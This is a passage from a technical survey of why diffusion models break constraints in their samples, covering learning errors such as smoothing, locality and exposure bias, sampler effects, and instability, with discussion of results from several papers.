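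This relative condition limits the denoiser's error to a fixed fraction of the correction that the ideal denoiser would make. With a limit of 50%, an error of 0.49 is acceptable where the right correction is 1, but the error must stay below 0.0005 where the right correction is 0.001. The denoiser must therefore locate the surface almost perfectly. A constant bias δ breaks the 50% condition for points within 2δ of the line, which is where the samples end up. Training does not enforce the condition, because the average error can be low even when the relative errors at these points are large.

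A sampler that would reach the surface in the limit can also be a sizeable distance from it when sampling stops early. Suppose the denoiser makes only half the required correction across the line, which is the borderline case of the 50% condition. Between t = 80 and t = 0.01, the ODE sampler reduces the typical distance to about 0.9, and ancestral sampling with very fine steps reduces it to about 0.04. An exact denoiser would leave 0.01. Ancestral sampling does better because it applies the denoiser's correction twice as strongly to offset the noise it adds. This gives no advantage against a constant bias, because the stronger correction pulls samples towards the wrong line.

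These theorems assume a smooth surface without edges, so they do not cover regions with boundaries, such as the set of traffic scenes without overlapping cars. They also take the learning error as given. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) relates the total error to the number of training examples instead. In its main theorem, the Wasserstein distance falls roughly as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of examples and k is the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels. For data with ten intrinsic dimensions, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

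## What do the networks fail to learn?

A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would only reproduce training examples. A model that generates anything new has therefore learned a different function, and whether its samples obey the constraint depends on how that function differs from the optimal one.

Experiments suggest that networks smooth over sharp jumps in the ideal denoiser, learn exact relations between features only roughly, and estimate each part of an image mostly from nearby pixels. This reliance on nearby pixels, called locality, may also explain some failures that researchers have attributed to other causes.

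### Memorisation and generalisation

For a finite training set x_1, …, x_n, the ideal denoiser is a weighted average of the examples:

D(x, t) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n, with w_i proportional to exp(−||x − x_i||²/(2t²)).

At high noise the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the mean of the training set. As t falls, the examples closest to the state x gain weight. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which the estimate pulls the state closer to one example, which gives that example more weight and strengthens the pull. That example's weight soon approaches 1, and the path ends there.

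Trained networks can memorise in this way, but they usually generate new images instead. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), networks trained separately on the same kind of data often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical images. This holds across architectures, training procedures and samplers, and even when the training sets have no examples in common. Two networks with no shared examples cannot both be copying when they produce nearly the same image, so they must depart from the memorising denoiser in similar ways. Many of their violations should then coincide too, because they would come from a shared bias rather than accidents of training.

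### Smoothing between separate values

In the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, the ideal denoiser tanh(x/t²) has a slope of 1/t² at x = 0, which is 100 at t = 0.1 and 10,000 at t = 0.01. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions. If a network's slope cannot exceed L and its output at x = 0 is 0, as symmetry suggests, then its output at x is at most L·|x| in size. The output is therefore strictly between −1 and +1 when |x| is below 1/L.

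An intermediate estimate need not lead to an intermediate sample, because the sampler can still carry the state away from the middle. Suppose that the denoiser is exact until the ideal slope exceeds L, and from then on returns L·x, cut off at −1 and +1. Near the middle, the sampling equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − L)·x/t,

so x grows in proportion to (1/t)^(L − 1) as t falls. Take an ODE sampler with very fine steps that stops at t = 0.01 and outputs the last estimate. If L = 2, about 0.3% of the samples end up between the two values. If L = 10, fewer than one in a trillion do. In this example, smoothing has to be severe before it produces many violations.

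*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports samples of this kind in trained models. A mode is a separate cluster in the data, and mode interpolation means generating samples in the gap between two clusters. The team trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples to see the gaps clearly, and some fell where the data have practically no probability.

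More training data and more sampling steps both made these samples rarer. When the team moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell into the wider gap. They also trained a model on 25 clusters arranged in a square grid, and the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours, even after they rotated the grid.

Aithal and colleagues compared the learned score with the true one, which they could calculate exactly. Near the end of sampling, the true score jumps sharply in the gaps, while the learned score changes smoothly. When they ran the same sampling procedure with the true score, it produced no interpolated samples. This is good evidence that learning error causes the interpolation, although the number of steps affects how often it occurs.

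Their experiment with simple shapes is harder to interpret. Each training drawing had three columns, reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability one half. About 5% of the generated drawings contained the same shape twice. Plain interpolation between pixels cannot explain this, because averaging a drawing with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint squares, and the generated squares were solid.

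The team argues that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They made a two-dimensional map of the activations in the network's middle layer, and drawings with two squares lay between those with only a top square and those with only a bottom square. But a drawing with both squares resembles both groups however the network produced it, so it could lie between them without any interpolation. The method used to make the map, t-SNE, also distorts distances.

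### A detector for interpolated samples

Aithal and colleagues used the steepness of the denoiser between modes to detect bad samples. Where the denoiser is steep, a small change in the state produces a large change in the estimate D(x, t). They therefore measured the variance of this estimate over a range of noise levels during sampling and discarded samples with high variance.

| Data | Violations removed | Valid samples kept |
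|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

For the simple shapes, this filter would reduce the share of violations from 5% to about 0.3%. It works less well on hands. Of 128 generated hands, the team labelled 40 as having missing or extra fingers, and the filter would reduce the share of wrong hands from 31% to about 10%. The team also chose a different range of noise levels for different data sets, using the last 15 steps for the three clusters and steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, for the shapes. Someone applying the method to new data would probably need labelled samples to choose a good range.

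The detector would miss a model that breaks an equation in the same way every time, because the variance reflects only how much the estimates change during sampling. In the earlier example of data on the line x1 + x2 = 1, a denoiser with a constant bias δ places every sample at distance δ from the line. The component of its estimate perpendicular to the line never changes during sampling, so the bias adds nothing to the variance.

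### Relations that hold only roughly

Many constraints have no separate clusters to interpolate between. The length of a shadow, for example, varies continuously with the position of the sun, and a model can violate the relation by getting the length slightly wrong. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* tests such relations with four kinds of synthetic drawing. Each obeys a coarse rule and a fine one:

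| Drawing | Coarse rule | Fine rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and tip of the shadow lie on a line |
| Two rectangles | The left one is taller | Heights and positions satisfy an exact equation |
| Two touching circles | The radii differ | One radius is √2 times the other |
| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower one is 1.5 times as large |

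The team trained a separate model for each kind of image, using 2,000 to 4,000 images 32 pixels wide, and generated 2,000 samples from each model. A program found the objects by colour and measured them. For the fine rules, they plotted one side of the relation against the other and calculated R², which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line.

| Drawing | Coarse violations | R² for the fine rule | Invalid images |
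|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | 1 | 0.85 | 30% |
| Two rectangles | 0 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Two touching circles | 0 | 0.57 | 42% |
| Two squares | 0 | 0.79 | 25% |

R² was close to 1 on the training images, so measurement error explains little of the scatter. An R² of 0.85 means the typical deviation from the fitted line is 39% of the quantity's standard deviation. For the circles, the typical deviation is 66%.

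The near-absence of coarse violations is less impressive than it looks. The program marked 25% to 42% of the samples as invalid because it could not find all the objects in them. Every training image contains all its objects, so a drawing without a sun breaks an even more basic constraint. The coarse rule for circles is also almost impossible to break, because two continuously varying radii are practically never equal.

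The fine rule for shadows only requires the network to make two lengths match. In the training images, the sun is always twice as high as the pole, so the shadow is exactly as long as the horizontal distance between the sun and the pole. Just ten samples satisfied the rule to within 1%, but this is a very strict test because the poles are 6 to 13 pixels high, and 1% of that is about a tenth of a pixel.

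The team argues that the ten samples were not copies, because each differed from its nearest training image. Most of that difference was in colour. When the team compared only the four lengths, the nearest training images were 0.01 to 0.04 image widths away. But only two lengths vary freely in the training drawings, so any valid drawing would closely match at least one of the 4,000. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model copied the geometry or learned the rule.

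Longer training raised R² for the shadows from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, but it then stayed there up to 4,000 passes. Using networks up to nine times as large or ten times as many training images made little difference.

### Does the training objective cause the failure?

The same study offers a proof that diffusion training is incompatible with learning exact relations. In its simplified data, one patch of an image is ζ·u and another is (1 − ζ)·v, where u and v are fixed patterns of length 1 and ζ is a random number between 0 and 1. The lengths of the two patches always add up to 1. The ideal denoiser averages over ζ, so the lengths of its two estimates also add up to 1 at every noise level. The theorem shows that a certain two-layer network gets this sum wrong by an amount that training does not reduce to zero.

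However, this network processes the patches separately, so its estimate for each patch depends only on the noisy version of that patch. If the two estimates add up to 1 for all inputs, both must be constant. The network therefore cannot satisfy the rule in any useful way, whatever its training objective. The exact minimiser of the objective does obey the rule. The theorem does not apply to networks that combine information from both patches, such as the U-Nets in the paper's experiments, which use attention to connect distant parts of an image.

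The simplified data show how a good denoiser can ignore a relation completely. Suppose ζ follows a bell curve with a small standard deviation σ, and consider the best denoiser that treats the patches separately. When the two noisy lengths don't add up to 1, this denoiser removes only a fraction t²/(σ² + t²) of the discrepancy, where t is the noise level. At low noise this fraction is close to zero, because each noisy patch already gives a good estimate of its own clean length. Solving the sampling equation shows that the final sum differs from 1 by an error with standard deviation √2·σ, the same as if the model had drawn the two lengths independently.

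Yet this denoiser's squared error at low noise is only about 2t², compared with t² for the ideal denoiser. It satisfies a loose bound on absolute error but fails the relative condition in Alieva and colleagues' theorem, which requires the denoiser to make a fixed share of the correction towards the constraint.

### Locality in convolutional networks

Kamb and Ganguli studied networks that process images partly separately by design. A convolutional network calculates each output pixel from a limited window of input pixels around it. The best denoiser under this restriction has the same form as the memorising one, but it calculates the weights separately for each pixel and compares only the windows:

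w_i(pixel) is proportional to exp(−||window of x − window of x_i||²/(2t²)).

Different parts of the image can then move towards different training examples. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same window, so they usually move towards the same example, but distant pixels are updated independently at any given step. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit their surroundings.

Convolutional networks also treat all positions alike, a property called translation equivariance, so a patch in a generated image can come from anywhere in a training image. Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies of the training images. Locality allows far more new combinations of patches, but it also lets the network violate any constraint that spans the whole image. For example, a patch showing a leg fits against the side of an animal's body even if the animal already has four legs.

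Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by adjusting the window size at each noise level and predicting what trained networks would generate from particular starting noise. For purely convolutional networks, the median r² between predicted and actual images was 0.94 to 0.96 on four collections of small images. The theory also reproduces images with the wrong number of limbs, which Kamb and Ganguli attribute to windows that are too small late in sampling.

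For networks with attention, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77, so the mosaic picture describes them only partly. A high r² is also weak evidence about any one constraint, because an extra limb may cover only a small share of the pixels.

Locality could also explain the repeated shapes in the experiment of Aithal and colleagues. At moderate noise, the average of the possible clean drawings can contain faint squares in several positions. A network that sharpens each faint square without using information about the others could end up with two solid ones. This would not require interpolation in the network's internal representation. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

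### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Connecting distant pixels should remove locality if the architecture causes it, but the data may encourage locality too. The title of a 2025 paper by Lukoianov and colleagues, *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, states this view, and the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) cites the paper. In most images, the correlation between two pixels weakens with distance. Once a denoiser has used the nearby pixels, the distant ones add little information, so even a network with access to the whole image may learn to rely on a small window.

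*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) specifies the window size more precisely. The best linear denoiser for data whose statistics are the same at every position is the Wiener filter, which averages over a neighbourhood of a certain radius. A local denoiser with a window of this radius performs well even on moderately large images. Windows above a critical size cause severe errors, because the number of examples needed to cover them grows exponentially with their size.

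A small window lets a model generalise from a limited training set, but it can exclude information that a constraint depends on. According to the same paper, real data have dependencies among more than two pixels at a time, and these extend further than pairwise correlations suggest. The constraint on how many legs an animal has is plausibly one of these dependencies.

*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) describes a related condition in terms of conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one part of an image gives about another once the surroundings are known. If distant regions add little information, a local denoiser is nearly as good as a global one. But this condition concerns the denoising error, and the two-patch example shows that a denoiser with a small error can still fail to learn a relation.

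### Rules that no pair of symbols reveals

The most direct test of the data's role uses networks that can combine information from the whole image. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine why image generators draw clear letters but arrange them into nonsense. One of their data sets contains rows of 8 or 16 parentheses, with an even number of opening parentheses and an even number of closing ones. Each parenthesis is equally likely to open or close, any two are independent, and the rule is visible only in the entire row.

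The ideal denoiser shows why this rule is difficult to learn. Write the symbols as −1 and +1. A denoiser that uses only the noisy symbol x_i would return m_i = tanh(x_i/t²). The ideal denoiser for the whole row returns

D_i = (m_i + P_i)/(1 + m_i·P_i),

where P_i is the product of m_j over all the other symbols. If every m_j is 0.5, then P_i is about 0.008 in a row of 8 and 0.00003 in a row of 16, so the other symbols have almost no influence. P_i becomes large only when all the others are fairly clear. By then the noise is so low that symbol i is usually clear as well, and the extra information rarely changes the estimate.

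The two denoisers therefore differ noticeably only in a narrow range of noise levels, and the ideal one's average loss is barely lower. But a sampler that uses the simpler denoiser chooses every symbol independently and breaks the rule half the time.

Lu and colleagues trained a U-Net with attention layers on half of the 128 valid rows of 8 parentheses, and on 5% of the 32,768 valid rows of 16. It soon learned to draw clear parentheses. With rows of 16, about half of its samples still broke the rule at the end of training, as they would by chance. With rows of 8, it began to reproduce training rows, but a quarter of its samples still broke the rule.

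Each image in another data set shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top two add up to the same number as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 follow this rule, and 200 of these were held out from training. Random digits would follow the rule about 7% of the time. A U-Net followed it in 20.6% of its samples and a transformer in about 90%.

The transformer had almost entirely memorised which digits go together, although its result might suggest that it had learned to add. Fewer than 0.5% of the samples from either network showed a held-out combination, even though 30% of the valid combinations were held out. The U-Net had partly memorised the combinations too, since random digits would have produced a held-out one about 2% of the time.

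### How a network becomes local during training

Lu and colleagues measured locality with a "local dependency ratio". They calculated how strongly the output for one symbol responds to each input pixel, squared these responses, and found the share that came from the symbol's own region. A ratio of 1 means the rest of the image has no influence. On the digits, the U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high, then fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as its samples began to satisfy the rule.

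A high ratio alone is not evidence of an error. For the rows of parentheses, the formula above implies that even the ideal denoiser has a ratio close to 1 at high noise. The team also estimated the ratio for two large image generators drawing a blackboard with formulas. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 for FLUX1 and from 0.45 to 0.97 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without the ideal ratio for comparison, these numbers do not show that locality caused the garbled formulas.

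The theoretical part of the study analyses a two-layer network in which every neuron receives all the symbols, so the architecture does not force it to be local. The proof assumes that single symbols are balanced and pairs are independent, as they are in the parenthesis rows. When training starts from small weights, the neurons that use only the symbol to be estimated grow fastest and soon dominate.

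At that point, training has trouble improving the network further. The gradient for a neuron's weight on another symbol is an average of products, with one factor depending on symbol i and the other on symbol j. The symbols are independent and balanced, so this average is zero. If every neuron used exactly one symbol, the gradient would never introduce a second.

Real training only comes close to this state, so the network can eventually leave it. In the team's runs with 8 and 16 symbols, the loss fell in three stages as the network learned first the best linear function, then the best function of a single symbol, and finally something close to the ideal denoiser. The theory therefore explains why the rule takes a long time to learn, but does not show that learning it is impossible.

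If pairwise independence causes the difficulty, a more complicated rule with correlated pairs should be easier to learn. Lu and colleagues tested this with balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis must have a matching closing one. After about 60,000 training steps, violations became rarer, and the U-Net then generated valid sequences absent from its training set. This comparison strongly supports the explanation because it used the same types of image and network as before.

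A network can become local even when independence is only approximate. The digits are only roughly pairwise independent, although Lu and colleagues describe them, too, as independent. Two zeros in the top row occur in one of the 670 valid combinations, compared with the 4.5 expected under independence. Letters in English are clearly correlated, yet models trained on images of common English words also invented words such as "profesing" and "pubility" before they began to copy. Early in training, correlations may be too weak for the network to learn to use information beyond each letter, even if they help later.

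### Errors from the decoder

Large image generators often add another network that can break constraints. In a latent diffusion model, an encoder compresses each training image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion model learns to generate latents, and a decoder turns them into images. Even if the diffusion model learned the distribution of latents exactly, the images would obey a constraint only if encoding and decoding preserved it.

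Compressing images into latents loses information, which is one reason the study of inter-feature rules trained its models directly on pixels. The loss matters most for equality constraints, because almost any reconstruction error breaks them. Counts usually survive compression unless the parts are so small that they merge. Errors in the generated latents can add to these violations, since the decoder learned from the latents of real images and may respond unpredictably to others.

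When the constraint has a residual, the decoder's contribution is easy to measure by passing real examples through the encoder and decoder and calculating the residual of the result. Improving the diffusion model cannot remove this part of the violation. Photographs usually have no formula for a residual, but the size of an error gives some indication of its source. A slightly distorted finger could come from the decoder, while a shadow on the wrong side of a building, which the study found in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX1, more likely comes from the diffusion model.

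## What errors does sampling add?

Sampling can violate constraints even with a perfect denoiser, because the sampler evaluates the denoiser at only a limited number of noise levels. If the denoiser is imperfect, the sampler can also reach noisy states unlike those the denoiser was trained on, where its errors may be larger.

### A perfect denoiser on a circle

Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A noisy point x at distance r from the centre could have come from anywhere on the circle, though nearby points are more likely. A clean point whose direction differs from that of x by an angle θ has a weight proportional to exp(r·cos θ/t²). The ideal denoiser returns the weighted average, which lies in the same direction as x, at a distance from the centre of

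I₁(r/t²)/I₀(r/t²) ≈ 1 − t²/(2r).

Here I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, and the approximation holds when t² is much smaller than r. If x is on the circle (r = 1), the average has radius 0.954 at t = 0.3, 0.995 at t = 0.1 and 0.99995 at t = 0.01.

A final Euler step to zero noise outputs this average. If that step starts at t = 0.3, the samples end up about 5% inside the circle, even with a perfect denoiser. Skipping the step would cause a larger error. At t = 0.1, the samples would keep noise with a spread of about 0.1, whereas taking the step leaves them 0.005 inside the circle.

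The shortfall comes from curvature, because the average of points on an arc lies inside the arc, whereas averaging points on a straight line gives another point on the line. The shortfall grows with the number of curved directions. On a sphere in 11 dimensions it is about 0.05 at t = 0.1, ten times the value for the circle. Any law that fixes a sum of squares has the same problem. For example, if several scenes have the same kinetic energy but different velocities, the average of their velocities has less energy.

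The error is far smaller for data with discrete values. For data at −1 and +1, the ideal estimate at x = 1 and t = 0.3 differs from 1 by less than a billionth. A large last step therefore doesn't distort a count, provided the sampler has settled on one by then.

Sampling also preserves the circle's symmetry. Each Euler step moves a point along the line joining it to the centre, so its direction from the centre never changes. The samples stay evenly spread around the centre, though none lies on the circle.

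The lowest noise level matters more here than the number of steps. The default schedule of Karras and colleagues takes its last step from t = 0.002, where the shortfall is two millionths. With the ideal denoiser, even a two-step sampler that goes from t = 80 to 0.1 and then to zero would typically reach a radius of about 0.96.

A trained network would probably do worse with those two steps. After the first, the state typically has a radius of about 0.13. Noised training points at t = 0.1 have radii of about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the network would have to extrapolate to a state almost nine standard deviations away.

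### How exposure bias arises

The term "exposure bias" comes from text generation. A model that learns to predict the next word sees only correct earlier words in training, but when it writes, it sees its own words, including the wrong ones. Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023), in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, gave an early account of the same mismatch in diffusion models. It arises as follows:

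1. In training, the network's input is always a real example plus Gaussian noise.
2. In sampling, the first input is pure noise, which is almost the same as a real example at the highest noise level.
3. The network's estimate is slightly wrong, and an Euler step from t to s carries a fraction 1 − s/t of that error into the next state.
4. The next state is therefore not quite a real example plus noise. The network has had less practice with such inputs, so its next error may be larger, and that error enters the following state too.

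Errors do not always build up. Suppose the state is off by a small amount e in some direction, and let J be the denoiser's slope in that direction, meaning how much its estimate changes per unit change in the state. After an Euler step, the old error has become

(s/t + (1 − s/t)·J)·e.

An existing error shrinks if J is between 0 and 1 and grows if J is above 1. In the earlier example of data on a straight line, the ideal J is 0 across the line, so errors in that direction shrink in proportion to the noise level. Along the line, J is close to 1 at low noise, so errors persist. Between two separate values, J can be as large as 1/t², so a tiny error can determine where the sample ends up.

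Exposure bias is partly a learning error and partly a sampling error. It occurs only if the denoiser is imperfect, because a perfect one returns the right average for any input, however unusual. It can occur even with infinitely fine steps, because the denoiser's own errors are enough to change which inputs it receives.

To measure the build-up, Ning and colleagues took real images 32 pixels wide, added noise up to some level, and ran ancestral sampling back from there. They then compared 50,000 results with real images, using FID:

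| Reverse steps | FID, standard training | FID, training with perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| 300 | 1.808 | 1.594 |
| 500 | 2.587 | 2.198 |
| 700 | 3.105 | 2.539 |
| 1,000 | 3.544 | 2.742 |

The rise in the middle column is weaker evidence of compounding errors than it seems. An image that needs only 100 of the 1,000 steps still shows most of the original, so the result is bound to resemble real data. With more noise, the network has to generate more of the picture, so FID would rise even if no error made a later one larger.

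The last column is more informative because it shows results from training with a little extra noise in each input. The network wasn't given this extra noise level and still had to predict only the original noise. This imitates the small errors that occur during sampling. The benefit was negligible over 100 sampling steps and substantial over 1,000, as one would expect if the training helped by stopping errors from building up. In a control experiment, the team also included the extra noise in the prediction target, and the results were worse than with standard training, so noisier inputs alone don't explain the benefit.

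The perturbation also makes the denoiser smoother, which reduces J and damps earlier errors. But in the experiments of Aithal and colleagues, smoothing caused samples to fall between separate values. The perturbation could therefore make some violations more common, and FID would not reliably show the increase.

The team also observed that models trained with 1,000 noise levels usually had their best FID when sampling took only 100 to 300 steps. If step size were the only source of error, more steps should never make FID worse.

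### Ten bouncing balls

Liang and colleagues directly tested the effect of this mismatch on constraints. They simulated 100,000 scenes, each with ten balls bouncing around a closed box for 100 frames without losing energy. The balls may not cross a wall or overlap. They trained a standard diffusion model on the scenes and sampled with 50 steps. In the generated scenes, 39.82% of frames contained an overlap and 6.01% had a ball partly outside the box. Violations of any size count toward these rates, even a barely visible overlap.

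The team then compared the network's clean estimates from noised training scenes with its estimates from states from its own sampling, at the same noise levels. They scored the estimates with a constraint loss, a residual that measures how far balls overlap or cross a wall. At high noise, the two kinds of input gave similar losses. At low noise, the loss was close to zero for the noised training scenes but stayed clearly above zero for the sampled states.

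Part of this difference is unavoidable. A lightly noised training scene shows almost exactly where every ball should be, so the network can hardly get it wrong. Many finished samples contain overlaps, so the estimates just before the end of sampling must contain them too. But the comparison explains why ordinary training does not fix the problem, because a model can look almost perfect on its training inputs and still break the rules in two frames out of five.

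It also explains why a penalty for violations can fail. When the penalty is applied to estimates from noised training scenes, there is little to penalise at low noise. The baselines allow a test of this. In the table, the energy error is the largest change in kinetic energy between successive frames. The bounce gap is the largest distance between a ball that turns sharply and the nearest thing it could have hit. Both are in the paper's units.

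| Method | Change to the standard model | Frames with a ball outside | Frames with an overlap | Energy error | Bounce gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | None | 6.01% | 39.82% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| PIDM | Penalty on noised training scenes from the start | 11.07% | 40.91% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| PIDM, fine-tuned | Same penalty, after standard training | 6.40% | 29.15% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| MPGD | Corrections during sampling only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 29.7 | 0.8 |
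| MBM | Corrections in the score, based on the noisy state | 0.36% | 0.16% | 510.9 | 1.7 |
| MBM++ | Corrections in the score, based on the clean estimate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.1 | 0.8 |
| Adjoint Matching | Training on generated scenes | 0.49% | 4.64% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| DPOK | Training on generated scenes by reinforcement learning | 2.04% | 1.69% | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| IMCD | Training on generated scenes, plus corrections | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
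| Simulator | | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

IMCD, the team's own method, has the network generate whole scenes from pure noise during training, with the same 50 steps as in normal use. After each of these runs, called rollouts, it measures the violations in the finished scene and adjusts the network by tracing their causes back through all the steps. It also keeps the ordinary denoising loss so that the scenes continue to resemble the data.

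The drop from 39.82% to 0.01% does not measure exposure bias, because at every sampling step IMCD also calculates how to reduce the violations and feeds the result to the network. When the team kept this information but trained on noised real scenes instead of rollouts, overlaps fell to 2.83% and boundary violations to 0.78%. So most of the improvement did not need rollouts, although rollouts removed nearly all the remaining violations.

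Comparing PIDM with Adjoint Matching and DPOK gives better evidence for the mismatch. All three penalise violations in training, and none normally needs corrections during sampling. PIDM, fine-tuned with a penalty on noised training scenes, left overlaps in 29.15% of frames, while the other two, which train on generated scenes, left them in 4.64% and 1.69%. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also differ in how they adjust the network. Adjoint Matching and DPOK also fit the data much worse overall, and the balls in their scenes often change direction without touching anything.

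Forcing corrections on a model that wasn't trained for them caused a different problem. MPGD removed every overlap and kept every ball inside, but at 50 steps the balls jittered, and the energy error was about 75 times that of the standard model. The error fell to 3.2 with 100 steps, 0.6 with 150 and 0.4 with 200, still with no violations of either rule. With more steps, each correction can be smaller. A test that checked only for overlaps would have given the 50-step version a perfect score, even though it badly violated conservation of energy.

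In traffic predictions, too, IMCD sometimes reduced one kind of error but increased another. On a German roundabout, it cut the share of predictions in which the main car left the road from 23.92% to 1.22%. But the largest sideways speed of any car rose from 0.49 to 1.06, compared with 0.06 in the real recordings. At a motorway-style merge, it cut off-road driving from 9.03% to 0.30% with almost no change in sideways speed.

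The study does not show how much of the standard model's failure comes from sampling in 50 steps. It varied the number of steps for MPGD but did not report the standard model's violations at 100 or 200 steps.

### Mistakes that the sampler preserves

In a Sudoku, the sampler can place a wrong digit early and fail to remove it. In *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026) trained diffusion models on completed puzzles. They represented each cell by nine numbers, with a one for the correct digit and zeros elsewhere, and used the position of the largest number at the end of sampling as the cell's digit. With 21 clues, ancestral sampling produced a valid grid only 31% of the time. The failed grids typically had a clear digit in each cell but broke the rules of Sudoku.

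The team then changed only the sampler. In the notation used here, an ancestral step from t to s moves the state to

D(x, t) + (s²/t²)·(x − D(x, t)) + fresh noise.

When the steps are small, s²/t² is close to 1, so the new state keeps most of the difference between the old state and the clean estimate. If the old state leans towards a wrong digit, the new one does too. The alternative, called Tweedie reprojection, drops this difference and adds noise of the full level s to the clean estimate. With the same trained network, this method solved 95% of the puzzles.

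Another approach, self-correction training, changes the training and keeps the standard sampler. The network first estimates a clean grid from a noised one. The procedure then adds new noise to this estimate, at a lower level, and trains the network to recover the original grid, so the network learns from inputs that contain its own errors. This raised the share of valid grids from 31% to 87%.

| Task | Ancestral sampling | Reprojection, same network | Ancestral sampling after self-correction training |
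|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 21 clues | 31% | 95% | 87% |
| Very hard Sudoku, one attempt | 5% | 26% | 22% |
| Latin square, 14 of 49 cells given | 71% | 99% | 98% |
| 14 queens on a board, 7 given | 53% | 83% | 74% |
| 14 queens, none given | 6% | 25% | 26% |
| Connections in a 12-node graph | 80% | 97% | 88% |

In a model that another team had trained on pictures of Sudokus with handwritten digits, reprojection increased the share of valid grids from 0.8% to 65.7% without retraining.

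These results show that the networks had learned much more about the rules than their samples suggested. Even when the network predicted a valid grid, the ancestral step could spoil it by mixing in the old state. When Drozdova and colleagues compared the two updates from identical states, cases where only the reprojected update was valid were much more common than cases where only the ancestral one was. The network also predicted valid grids less often from the states that ancestral sampling reached, as expected from exposure bias.

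But reprojection can be less accurate than ancestral sampling. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the denoiser is perfect. Ancestral sampling with very many steps then reproduces that distribution, while reprojection produces samples with variance ½ because it keeps pulling them towards the average. This loss of variety is harmless in a puzzle with a single solution. In photographs, however, the difference between the state and the estimate can contain real detail, and the team warns against using reprojection for them.

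Errors from learning also remain. Even with reprojection, the model solved only a quarter of the very hard puzzles and placed 14 queens correctly from scratch only a quarter of the time.

The training experiments suggest that the network's own mistakes are the most useful unfamiliar states to train on. Self-correction, which trains on those mistakes, helped more than perturbing the inputs as Ning and colleagues did, or putting random wrong symbols into the training grids. But self-correction also had an advantage unrelated to exposure bias, because it used about 43% more computation per training step for the same number of steps.

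### When small errors make the steps unstable

Sampling in finite steps can also greatly amplify a rare learning error. Zhou (2026) proves in *Score Accuracy Along the Forward Diffusion Does Not Certify Numerical Stability* that this can happen however small the average score error is.

The construction changes the score only very far from the data, where noised training examples almost never fall, by adding a strong pull back towards the centre. With infinitely fine steps, this pull is harmless because it weakens as the state moves inwards, but a finite step can overshoot. Suppose the pull changes x to x − 0.01·x³ in one step, ignoring the sampler's other updates. A state at 5 moves to 3.75. A state at 20 overshoots to −60, then to 2,100, then to about −93 million.

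Smaller steps raise the threshold beyond which a state overshoots, so fewer paths cross it. But those that do have more steps in which to grow, and in the proof this growth outweighs the rarity of such paths. As the number of steps increases, the typical sample converges to the right result, but the average size of the samples and their Wasserstein distance from the data grow without limit. The same holds for ODE samplers.

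The ODE itself was unstable in Beyler and Bach's example of diverging paths. In Zhou's example, the learned process is stable and almost identical to the exact one, so the error comes only from the finite steps.

A small average score error therefore cannot guarantee a small average violation. We can infer little from this about how often violations occur, because the runaway samples can be arbitrarily rare.

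Zhou also deliberately trained a small neural network to produce the harmful pull, using 8 × 8 images whose only correct value was zero. In normal sampling, the network stayed close to the exact paths, with errors of 0.012 to 0.024. When the sampler started inside the faulty region, the values grew by a factor of 8 to 15 over eight steps. The experiment shows that a real network can contain such a fault without any sign of it in normal use. It does not show that ordinary training produces such a fault, or measure how rare such paths are in ordinary models.

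Limiting the denoiser's estimates to the range of possible pixel values removes the instability, because every step then moves the state towards a bounded region. Many image models already do this. The instability would also produce extremely large values, so it probably doesn't explain a clear picture of a six-fingered hand.

### How to separate learning error from sampling error

The most direct test is to replace the trained denoiser with the exact one and leave the sampler unchanged. Any violations that remain come from sampling. Aithal and colleagues did this for their clusters of numbers, and the interpolated samples disappeared. Nobody knows the exact denoiser for photographs or fluid flows, so researchers need indirect tests for those.

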